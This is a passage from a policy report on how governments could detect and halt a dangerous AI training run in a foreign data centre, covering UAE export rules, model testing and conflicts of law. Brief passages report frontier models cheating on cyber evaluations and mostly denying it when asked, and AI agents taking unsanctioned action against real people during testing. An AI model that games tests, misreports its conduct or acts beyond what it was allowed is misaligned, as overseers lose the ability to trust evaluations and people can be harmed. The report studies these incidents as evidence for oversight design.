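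UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can now receive advanced chips without a licence, but this exemption does not cover state-owned companies. G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 have separate, temporary approval. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries also have approval: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Anthropic is not on the list, and the Bureau gave no reason. The Bureau published the rule less than two weeks after lifting its controls on Anthropic's models, but the timing alone is poor evidence that the omission is connected to those controls, and Anthropic may not have wanted approval. Any company not on the list can apply. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. They consider US national security and foreign policy interests,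 including the applicant's record of complying with export rules. The rule does not require them to ask what the applicant plans to train or how it would respond to a dangerous test result.

In *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a note from the law firm Skadden, Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) stress that the final recipient and every end user must have approval. A developer that rents computers probably does not count as an end user, because the Bureau has long treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export of the chips. The San Francisco developer could therefore train in Abu Dhabi on Microsoft's or Amazon's machines without being on the list. To buy its own chips and install them there, it would need approval or a licence.

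The Bureau expects the rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year across all kinds of goods. Each application for chips gave the Bureau a chance to ask about the data centre and set conditions. Approved buyers must still obey other export controls, including those on weapons-related uses and, since November, on supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

### If G42 becomes an American company

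The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau issues a further notice. The Bureau expects both to have become "U.S. companies" by then, and if they have not, they must apply to keep their approval. The rule does not define "U.S. companies". According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, but a company can have American shareholders without being incorporated or managed in the United States.

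Suppose G42 owns the building in the invented case. The UAE would remain the host state because the building would still be there, but the landlord would be American, so a US court could order G42 to cut off its tenant.

Core42 becoming American would matter more if Core42, rather than the US cloud provider, ran the computers. With Core42 as it is now, the UAE would be both host state and provider state, and the United States would have to act through the developer or the chips. If Core42 became American, the United States would again be the provider state and could order Core42 to end the job.

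How well such an order worked would depend on what had changed inside the company. If G42 only created a parent company in Delaware, a US court could order the parent to tell its Emirati subsidiary to stop the run, but the staff who could do so would still be in Abu Dhabi and subject to Emirati law. If G42's senior managers and much of its property moved to the United States, the company would have more to lose by disobeying.

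If American investors gained real control of G42, the UAE could lose some practical influence. Sheikh Tahnoon could no longer count on stopping the cluster by instructing the landlord, and might have to use the state's formal powers.

### The May 2025 agreement

The July rule refers to a technology agreement that the two governments made in May 2025 and do not appear to have published in full. The Bureau describes it only as a deal to ensure "robust" cooperation in critical technologies, including AI and semiconductors. According to a White House fact sheet from that month, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own, to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States, and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

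When Trump toured the Gulf that May, the administration had not disclosed many important details of the chip deals, and Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* suggests it might not yet have decided them. But the amount of computing was clearly large, and Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* says G42 was due to receive far more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed.

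None of the public descriptions mentions a test for dangerous abilities, a duty to report a training run, or a power to halt one. An unpublished annex could contain such terms, but neither government has claimed that it does. The protections they have described concern who gets the chips and how to prevent theft or diversion of the technology. These also matter for safety, since a thief could use a stolen checkpoint to resume a halted run, but they do not cover what should happen when the developer's own model reaches a trigger.

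### The argument over the July rule

The Bureau justified the July rule mainly by the UAE's value as an ally. It cited military cooperation against Iran, over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's system for controlling trade in sensitive goods. The Bureau also keeps an export control officer in the country, which gives it some ability to check where chips have gone.

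Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the change would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His company is one of the rule's main beneficiaries.

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy take the opposite view in Just Security, arguing that the United States gave up security conditions it had imposed on earlier shipments and now has less visibility into Gulf data centres and less legal authority over them. They could find no new Emirati security commitments in return. They also point out that, before the department approved the November 2025 sales, Sheikh Tahnoon had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy.

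One of their criticisms is now weaker. They warned in July that the rule removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, but the November rule introduced a licence requirement for large-scale use of that kind, including in the UAE.

Their point about visibility still holds, and it matters more for a dangerous training run. A licence could have required the operator to report large runs, admit inspectors, or obey a halt order. There is no public sign that the earlier licences did any of this, so the July rule probably removed a convenient place to add a safeguard against dangerous training rather than an existing safeguard. The Bureau could still write such terms into the approved list, and the expiry of G42's approval in April 2027 would be an obvious time to do so.

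### Section 4 of the moratorium bill

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* proposes a much stricter policy. The bill, which Congress has not passed, is separate from his proposed ban on superintelligence. Its main provision would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress had passed laws to protect the public. To discourage the industry from building elsewhere, Section 4 would forbid exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws.

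The comparison covers much more than AI safety. The foreign country's laws would have to be comparable to American ones under which:

- the government reviews and approves AI products before release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI and do not lose their jobs to it;
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs;
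- local communities can reject a data centre.

Few countries, if any, have all of this in law, and the United States does not. The bill also does not specify how officials would decide whether a foreign law was comparable.

Section 4 has no exemption for American companies, so Microsoft could not send new chips to its own data centre in Abu Dhabi unless the UAE changed its laws. The section would therefore constrain an American developer looking for a more permissive country far more than the headquarters test would. But the required safety review applies to products before release, so a country could meet that standard and still have no power over a model during training, much like the EU under its AI Act. To make dangerous runs stoppable, Congress could replace the long list of conditions with a single requirement that the host state be able to inspect a large training run and order it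 to stop.

### Machines already installed

By week six, the chips are in Abu Dhabi and working. The Bureau could remove the cloud provider from the approved list quickly, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. But the provider would lose only the right to receive more chips without a licence. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, so the Bureau could not ask the company to turn them off remotely.

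Cutting off spare parts would also take too long to stop a training run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Even if each one had permanently destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost less than 3 per cent of its capacity.

Export law can make it illegal to keep using a chip. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to use or service an item they know has been involved in a violation of the export rules. In its May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using certain chips. Baker McKenzie reads this as relief from General Prohibition 10, which suggests that the Bureau could withdraw that relief.

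The prohibition would not normally apply in the hypothetical case, because the chips arrived lawfully. It could apply if the provider had agreed to obey halt orders as a condition of the export and then broken that condition. The landlord, the provider and any American maintenance company that knew of the violation would then risk penalties for keeping the machines running. A well-drafted condition could make an export approval a legal basis for stopping a run, though someone in Abu Dhabi or at the provider would still have to end the job.

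Existing controls on dangerous uses are too narrow to fill the gap. Under the Bureau's 2025 policy statement, supplying chips to train a model for a Chinese company may require a licence if the supplier knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That does not cover the San Francisco developer. Even for a Chinese developer, a test showing that a model could help make a biological weapon would not prove that anyone intended to use it that way.

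The United States would have more influence through the chips it has not yet delivered. Most of the Abu Dhabi campus is still to be built, so the Emirati leadership would have a strong reason to halt one customer's run if refusing put the rest of the campus at risk. In its November rule, the Commerce Department similarly warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion of the chip controls, or restrict their imports. The threat of withholding chips will weaken as the campus fills, although its owners will eventually need newer ones.

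## Who has the evidence to decide that a trigger has been reached

Threatening to withhold chips might persuade the Emirati leadership to halt a run, but somebody first has to establish that the model is dangerous. In week six of the hypothetical case, the only evidence is one test result on an engineer's screen in California. Before a government can determine that a trigger has been reached, it has to learn that the run exists, measure its scale, obtain a checkpoint, test it and interpret the results. If it orders a halt, it also has to confirm that training has stopped.

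The table treats the four states as different countries, although the United States holds three of the positions in the Abu Dhabi case. "Law" means the powers that exist now, mainly in the United States, the UAE and the EU. "Practice" means what the state could do if its law allowed it.

| Step | Home state | Host state | Provider state | Chip-supplier state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that the run exists | Law: some disclosure duties, but no general duty to report a run. Practice: strong, because the staff know the plan. | Law: can inspect the site. Practice: can tell that the building is busy, but not why. | Law: no general duty to report. Practice: strong, because the provider bills for the job. | Law: can add reporting terms to an export licence. Practice: knows who bought the chips. |
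| Measure its scale | Law: few powers to demand records. Practice: exact, from the developer's logs. | Law: can demand site records. Practice: a rough estimate from electricity use. | Law: can get usage records in a criminal case. Practice: a close estimate. | Law: licence terms only. Practice: an upper limit, from the number of chips. |
| Obtain a checkpoint | Law: needs a new statute or a criminal case. Practice: strong, because staff can copy it. | Law: can seize disks if local law permits. Practice: weak if the files are encrypted. | Law: needs a warrant. Practice: weak if the files are encrypted. | Law: almost none. Practice: almost none. |
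| Test it | Law: no power to compel a test. Practice: strong with the developer's staff and tools. | Law: can test what it lawfully seizes. Practice: weak without the developer. | Law: none. Practice: has machines but not the tools. | Law: none. Practice: none. |
| Interpret the results (needs no legal power) | Practice: strong if officials can question the staff. | Practice: depends on the host's own experts. | Practice: weak. | Practice: weak. |
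| Make the finding | Law: a voluntary US process for cyber abilities only. Practice: good, if the assessors are independent. | Law: no procedure for unreleased models. Practice: leaders might decide on thin evidence. | Law: no procedure. Practice: needs another state's evidence. | Law: no procedure. Practice: needs another state's evidence. |
| Confirm that training stopped | Law: a court can supervise its own order. Practice: can look for other copies, but not enter the hall. | Law: can inspect the site. Practice: strong for that site only. | Law: could attach reporting to a halt order. Practice: strong for that provider's machines only. | Law: needs licence terms and the host's consent. Practice: weak. |

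The home state's weakness is mostly legal, and Congress could address it with a single statute giving an American agency the power to demand a test. The host's weakness is mostly practical. The Emirati government already has enough power over the hall, but it can't create a team of experienced testers by passing a law. The provider state can help at the beginning and the end but has little to contribute in between.

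### Why the evidence sits with the developer

A developer usually tests its model many times during training. If a score jumps in week six, the staff can run the same test on week five's checkpoint, and they know whether a colleague changed the test or the training data in the meantime. An outsider who obtains one checkpoint has none of this history.

The staff also know how to do what researchers call elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do. A partly trained model may ignore instructions or answer in a strange format. To find its real limits, testers may train it briefly on similar tasks, give it tools such as a search engine, let it make many attempts, and remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

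Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. If the model gives a novice a correct plan for making a dangerous pathogen, the tester knows it has that capability, but a useless answer may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the tester asked badly. An outside team with weak tools can therefore confirm that a trigger has been reached more easily than it can rule this out.

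High scores can mislead too. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. A model that finds the answers to a hacking test has not necessarily shown that it can hack, so the tester has to read the record of what the model did as well as the score.

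Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that, for this work, the US government lacks access to the models, the latest methods, and people with the developers' expertise. The government does have classified intelligence, secure computers and specialists in biological and other weapons. These specialists may know which steps in making a weapon defeat most people who try, and a developer may not. The best assessment of the engineer's result would therefore draw on both the developer's knowledge and the government's.

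Even then, they might disagree about what counts as reaching the trigger. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating biological or cyber abilities, and no accepted measures at all for loss of control or AI self-improvement. If the trigger were "can do most of the work of designing a stronger successor", the decision would depend heavily on who interpreted the tests.

Relying on the developer creates a conflict of interest, because a bad result could interrupt its own run. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting may become unreliable as companies' incentives to obscure results grow. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has begun to host would reduce this problem. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), their role covers training pipelines as well as finished models and includes reporting incidents, much like that of the supervisors who sometimes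 work inside banks. But they have no official power to decide that a trigger has been reached.

### What the UAE would need to test a checkpoint

If the developer refuses to cooperate and Emirati officials decide to test the model themselves, they need every part of a checkpoint, which may be spread over many disks, and the index that shows how the parts fit together. They also need the software that defines the model's structure, because without it the weights are just a long list of numbers.

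Hardware is the easiest requirement for the testers to meet. The 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would fit in the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. They would need somewhat more chips to leave room for the calculations, but still only a tiny fraction of those in the cluster.

If the files are encrypted, the officials also need the keys, which may be in San Francisco. If the cloud provider holds the keys, its local staff might be able to help. But US law generally forbids American providers to give the contents of a customer's files directly to a foreign government unless the two countries have an agreement that allows it. Britain and Australia have such agreements with the US. Without one, the UAE would normally have to ask the US government for help.

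Another possible source is the chips' memory, which holds the weights while the job is running, usually in readable form. Technicians might copy them with the operator's help before ending the job. Cutting the power is the quickest way to stop the run, but it would erase the copy in memory, which could be the only one the host is able to test.

The tests themselves can be dangerous. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) identifies the agents as Anthropic and OpenAI models. The institute had given them internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. Afterwards it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet controls and began monitoring tests as they ran (AI Security Institute, *Building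 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It had resumed most of its testing by the start of October. An improvised team in Abu Dhabi would be more likely to make such a mistake.

A more realistic plan is for the developer to run the tests in the hall while Emirati inspectors choose some of the tasks and watch. The inspectors would have to make sure the developer did not substitute a weaker model. They could record a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint files when they secured the disks, then compare it with the fingerprint of the files the developer loaded. They would still depend on the developer to make an honest effort to draw out the model's full capabilities.

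### The American, British and European testers

The main US testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the Commerce Department and has no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has stopped publishing its research. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

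The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with developers, so it could test a model trained in Abu Dhabi as easily as one trained in Texas. Anthropic is exploring data centres in other democratic countries, though these might mostly serve users rather than train models. It says that it submits its systems to both CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute for evaluation before deployment. But that evaluation may come months after one of the developer's engineers sees a result suggesting that a trigger has been reached.

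Executive Order 14409 goes a little further. Its voluntary scheme lets developers ask whether "model(s) under development" meet a classified threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order sets no condition on where the model was trained, so the San Francisco developer could ask about its Abu Dhabi checkpoint in week six. But the threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon might not meet it.

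According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalised the scheme's detailed terms in August but did not release them. The terms could be narrower or broader than the order.

The UK institute has tested, by consent, many American models for which Britain was not the home, host or provider state. Its access does not depend on where the developer trained the model. It can also share its methods widely. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that other national institutes, including the American one, use its open-source testing software.

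In September 2026 the White House showed how easily it could interrupt this arrangement when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official explained, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The request came just after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

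The administration then dropped the request, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 chips like the one in the earlier estimate would perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, so a similar loss of access during training could last for much of a run. The official's reason depended entirely on the developer's nationality, so renting computers in Abu Dhabi, or even in Britain, would not have exempted the companies from the request.

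Britain has no law it could use instead. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists missing powers over access to models, insufficient controls on training, and no power to halt deployment. The committee treats the American and Chinese companies that build most leading models as outside the UK's jurisdiction. That is fair only for companies with no staff or customers in Britain, since a British law could make access a condition of doing business there.

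The AI Security Institute observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. This is a reason to test models during training, but the institute also says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal right of access. Article 92 of the AI Act, as enacted in 2024, lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the model or its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine. The right applies to models on the EU market wherever they were trained, so it could cover a model trained in Abu Dhabi and sold in Germany. It probably does not cover a new model still in training, even in a German data centre, because the Act excludes development before release.

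Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to lighter tests at set points before release, but they run those tests themselves. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. They included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so far fewer of them could test a frontier model.

### Runs in two places, and late discoveries

A developer might train one model in Abu Dhabi and Germany at once. As with a run split between cloud providers, neither host could measure the total computation by itself. In one common method, each site keeps a complete copy of the model, trains it on different data and regularly exchanges updates with the other. Either host could then seize a whole checkpoint and test it. If each site instead holds different layers of the model, neither host would have enough of it to test.

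Stopping one site may also achieve little. If the developer had a complete copy of the model in Germany, it could continue training there on half the machines while Emirati officials were still testing their copy. The home state is better placed to discover this because the same staff in California control both sites.

A different problem arises if the developer does the first stage in Abu Dhabi, then moves the checkpoint to Germany, where the model learns through reinforcement learning to carry out long research tasks. The model might pass every test in Abu Dhabi because it does not yet have the dangerous ability, then fail in Germany, where officials would have seen only the smaller stage of the run. To understand what had changed, they would need the developer's records of the first stage, including the total computation and earlier test results.

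Reinforcement learning can also involve more than two countries. Data centres in several places can produce the model's attempts at tasks and send them to a single site that adjusts the weights. An inspector at any of the other sites would see what looked like ordinary inference, so a duty to declare the whole run would have to cover every site and every stage.

A trigger may also be discovered only after training ends, for example when a researcher gives the model a new tool. By then there is no run to stop. The host country may not have a checkpoint either, because the developer may have deleted its files in Abu Dhabi and kept the weights in California. The useful measures at that point are to restrict access to the model, secure the weights and forbid further training from them.

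Investigators would also want the old checkpoints, to find out when the ability appeared and whether the developer missed or ignored it. Storage is expensive and developers routinely delete old checkpoints, so a law would have to specify which ones to keep. If the model is already on sale in Europe by then, the AI Office could use its right of access, even though it could not have stopped the training.

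### Bias at home and in the host state

The developer's home state can usually assess the model best because it can question the staff, examine the whole history of the run and, if its laws allow, order the developer to help. But it also gains the most if its own company stays ahead. It taxes the company, may want the model for its armed forces, and may fear that a foreign rival will continue if its own developer stops.

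The US arrangements do little to counter this charge. ABC News reports that CAISI's staff now informally report to the White House, and that critics fear the administration could mute findings to suit the industry. Others think the change could bring the centre more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders cannot easily check because the centre no longer publishes its findings.

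Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both helps set the classified threshold and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, because they do not depend on developers for money. This would help against pressure from the companies, but it would not reassure a government that distrusts the United States, because the Defense Department would choose the centres.

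A home state can also be too harsh on its own companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users. A government that can act so quickly could declare that a trigger has been reached to punish a developer it dislikes. Independent assessors would protect against both this and favouritism.

The host state has competing interests. Some, such as the rent and Sheikh Tahnoon's control of the landlord, give it reason to let the run continue.

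The host country also has incentives to stop a run. To test a checkpoint without the developer, the host needs the decrypted weights, which would give it a copy of the model. Laboratories in the United Arab Emirates build competing models, so a developer training there could reasonably suspect that a safety inspection was partly an attempt to obtain its technology. The host could also threaten to halt the run to get better terms on chips.

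A state outside the dispute could offer a second opinion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the UK's AI Security Institute is well placed to be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. It already works with American and European testers in an international network. The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, which should make results from different countries easier to compare. The UAE is not among the members listed in the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

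The most credible arrangement under present conditions is for the developer and the home state's specialists to run most of the tests, and for the UK institute to receive the raw results and repeat some of the tests. The same government need not both run the tests, which mainly requires skill, and make the finding, which mainly requires independence. But the institute has its own interests, because it depends on developers' goodwill and could lose access to the next model after an unwelcome finding. Britain is also home to Google DeepMind, so the UAE might reasonably ask another body for the second opinion on one of that laboratory's runs.

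## When governments disagree, or none of them acts

A second opinion from London might settle what the model can do, but the American and Emirati governments could still disagree about whether to stop the training run. Suppose Congress has by now passed a law that lets the government halt training runs, and an American agency uses it in week six. The UAE wants the run to continue because other customers are watching how it treats this customer.

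### The United States orders a halt and the UAE resists

The Emirati government could forbid anyone in the country to obey the American order, or it could take over the data hall. The nearest precedent is from the 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline. Appleton (1984), in *Dresser Industries*, describes how Dresser France, a French subsidiary of a Dallas company, had agreed to supply 21 gas compressors built with technology licensed from its parent. After the United States forbade the delivery, the French government requisitioned the compressors and ordered the company to ship them.

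On 26 August a Soviet ship left for Riga with three of Dresser France's compressors. Two hours later the Commerce Department asked for an order barring the company from all transactions in American goods and technical data, and it got one the same day. Twelve days later it narrowed the ban to oil and gas. A federal court refused to suspend the ban, and the dispute ended that November before any American court had decided whether the United States could regulate the French company.

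Dresser said that its employees in France risked criminal penalties if they disobeyed the French order. The United States could only punish the company afterwards. The compressors already existed, but an engineer in California can cancel a training run in seconds. An Emirati ban on obeying the American order would have little effect on that engineer unless he planned to travel to the UAE. To keep the run going, the UAE would have to disconnect the computers from outside networks and put its own people in charge before the developer acted.

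Only three of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run needed significant manual work, because software handled the rest. At that rate, the Emirati team might keep a seized run going for two or three weeks before it hit a fault they could not fix alone, though a larger cluster would break down more often. This is the most dangerous way the two governments could disagree, because the model would be training without the people best able to test it.

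A Dutch court also rejected the American claim in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), in which a French buyer sued the Dutch subsidiary of an American company over a delivery that the pipeline controls had stopped. According to Appleton, the court held that the United States could not rely on the protective principle against such a subsidiary unless American national security or creditworthiness was at stake. A halt order based on a credible biological-weapons result would come closer to that exception than the pipeline controls did.

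### Laws that forbid obedience

A blocking statute forbids companies to comply with particular foreign laws. The EU has had one since 1996, so it could matter if the cluster were in Germany. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021) explains what the statute requires of companies.

Iran's state-owned Bank Melli bought telecommunications services for its German branch from a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom. In 2018 the United States restored sanctions that threatened non-American companies dealing with the bank. About half of Telekom's turnover came from the United States. Telekom ended all the bank's contracts early without giving a reason, and the bank sued.

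The judges held that the EU's ban on complying with the sanctions applied even though no American authority had ordered Telekom to do anything. A company may end such a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying the American law, it has to prove that it was not. If it cannot, a German court could treat the termination as void, unless this would cause the company disproportionate losses. A company can also ask the European Commission for an exemption, and the judges considered it relevant that Telekom had apparently not asked.

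A cloud provider's German subsidiary would struggle to meet that burden of proof. If it ended the job hours after a public American halt order, nobody would believe it had another reason. It would do best to ask for an exemption at once and keep evidence of the harm it would suffer if it disobeyed the United States.

But the statute would not help the German government much. It covers only the foreign laws on its list, so the Commission would first have to add the American halt law. The United States put the International Criminal Court itself on its sanctions list on 9 October 2026, and Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the Commission to activate the statute promptly. Eight weeks later, on 4 December, the EU's justice commissioner still gave no clear answer about using it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin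 belirsizlik sürüyor*. The developer would need far less time than that to end a job. The statute covers companies incorporated in the EU, such as the provider's German subsidiary, but not the San Francisco company or its engineers in California.

European courts can also obstruct a foreign order through ordinary contract law. De Brauw's *Terminating contracts due to US sanctions* (2019) describes how the Dutch software company Exact stopped distributing its products to Cuba after an American investment firm bought the company. A Dutch court ordered Exact to continue. If the San Francisco developer accepted the halt order, it would not bring such a case, but a European partner with a share in the run might.

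China has harsher rules, which took effect on 13 April 2026 and are described in Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. Once Chinese officials identify a foreign measure as improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. Chinese companies that suffer losses can sue. If a foreign company takes part in the measure, officials can put it on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze its property in China and restrict its trade. They can do the same to companies it controls.

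These rules could affect a Malaysian data centre that cut off a Chinese developer to comply with the American chip rule of November 2026. A Chinese court has already applied an older law broadly in a similar case. Morrison Foerster's *China’s Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026) reports on a Singaporean shipping carrier that refused to transport goods made by Hikvision, a Chinese camera manufacturer, because of American export controls. The customer was a Hong Kong company, and Singapore law governed the contract. The Shanghai Maritime Court applied the Chinese law anyway and awarded damages. A Malaysian operator with property in China might therefore have to pay damages for obeying the American rule, and might lose its supply of chips if it didn't obey.

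### Excuses in an American court

Suppose the UAE forbids the cloud provider's local staff to end the job, the staff obey, and the US government seeks a fine from the provider in an American court. The provider could plead foreign state compulsion, a defence that can excuse a breach of American law when foreign law required it. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign State Compulsion*, the American law must allow the defence, the foreign penalty must be severe and likely, and the company must have tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

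The leading case is *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958). A Swiss company was suing in the United States, and the court ordered it to produce records that Swiss law forbade it to disclose. When it failed to produce them all, the court dismissed its claim. The Supreme Court held that dismissal was too severe, because the company risked prosecution in Switzerland, had tried to comply and had not colluded with the Swiss authorities. A Chinese company lost a similar argument in *Richmark v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992). It had resisted disclosure for months before mentioning Chinese law, and then failed to ask its government for permission.

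A cloud provider that wanted the run to continue would have difficulty showing good faith. In the Dresser case, the US government argued that the company had encouraged France to requisition the compressors. It also produced testimony that an executive responsible for Dresser's compressor business could have told the French subsidiary to obey the American controls. A provider would face the same accusation if it quietly asked Sheikh Tahnoon for an order, or if its engineers in Virginia could have ended the job but left the decision to their colleagues in Abu Dhabi.

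The defence protects the company's money but does not stop the run. Congress could exclude it from a halt law. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, no general rule of international law requires a state to excuse a company because another country's law conflicts with its own. A fairer statute might keep the defence for someone who could act only in the UAE, but deny it to anyone who could have stopped the run from the United States.

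Courts can also apply comity, the practice of giving weight to another state's interests even when no rule compels them to. American buyers of vitamin C sued Chinese manufacturers in 2005 for fixing export prices and won a judgment of about $147 million after a 2013 jury verdict. The Second Circuit ordered the case dismissed in *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2021). It carefully considered the Chinese commerce ministry's account of Chinese law, without treating it as conclusive, and found that China had required the manufacturers to fix prices, so they could not have obeyed both countries' laws.

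That case took 16 years and concerned the price of vitamins. A judge deciding whether to halt a possibly dangerous run would have hours or days, and the request would come from the US government. The judge might reduce a provider's fine out of comity, but would be much less likely to refuse the order on that ground.

The older Third Restatement had a more useful rule. A state generally may not require someone to do something in another country that the law there prohibits. Under that rule, the United States should not order a technician in Abu Dhabi to enter a command that UAE law prohibits, but it could order an engineer in California to send the same command remotely. The rule is easy to apply to people, but it leaves open where a remote command counts as taking effect.

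A company under conflicting orders often decides which government to obey before any court rules, and it tends to choose the one that can do it more harm. Allseas, a Dutch-Swiss company laying the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, suspended its work almost overnight when the United States threatened sanctions (Voetelink 2022). Dresser France, whose factory and workers were in France, obeyed the French government. The government that can do more harm is the United States for the American cloud provider and the UAE for G42, at least while G42's managers and property remain there.

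### The UAE orders a halt and the United States objects

If Emirati officials order the halt and the Americans think the test result was a false alarm, the UAE has the stronger legal position. The machines are on its territory, and the United States has no right to keep them running there. American courts would be reluctant to help the developer recover its disks, because under the act of state doctrine they generally do not question the validity of a foreign government's official acts within its own territory.

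The United States could still resist any part of the Emirati order that needed the developer's help. It could use export controls to bar the developer from handing over encryption keys or readable weights. The UAE could then stop the run but not test the model, so it might have to keep a cluster idle based on one result. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day, and the landlord, the provider and the developer would argue about who should pay.

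China recently raised an objection of this kind against the EU. According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, on 19 August 2026 the Chinese justice ministry declared that certain EU measures in foreign-subsidy investigations were "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction measures". These investigations examine whether subsidies from foreign governments give companies an unfair advantage in Europe. If a Chinese developer trained a model in Germany and German officials demanded test records from its Beijing office, China could make a similar declaration. The company would then risk penalties at home for complying, though German officials could still stop the machines.

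An objection from the home state therefore makes it harder to find out whether a halt was justified. If the halt was unjustified, the developer loses time and money. The greater danger is that the United States helps the developer resume the run at home with the model still untested.

### Neither government acts

A more ordinary failure would be for each government to leave the matter to the other. American officials might assume that the UAE supervises its own data centres, while Emirati officials assume that the United States is watching the company because it is American. Neither country has a law that clearly requires anyone to act.

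The duty of due diligence in international law fits this situation. It requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing serious harm to other states. A state that takes those steps has fulfilled the duty even if the harm still occurs.

The duty grew out of disputes about pollution. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In the *Trail Smelter* award of 1941, an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applies only when the case is serious and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible even though a private company ran the smelter.

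In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The International Court of Justice held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. The state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them against private companies, and assess beforehand any project that risks significant harm across the border. The judges found that Uruguay had not notified Argentina as a treaty between them required, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution.

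In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the court applied the duty to greenhouse gases. It found that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters under its jurisdiction. It also found that an injured state can hold each wrongdoing state responsible separately, even when the harm has many causes. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and courts take them seriously.

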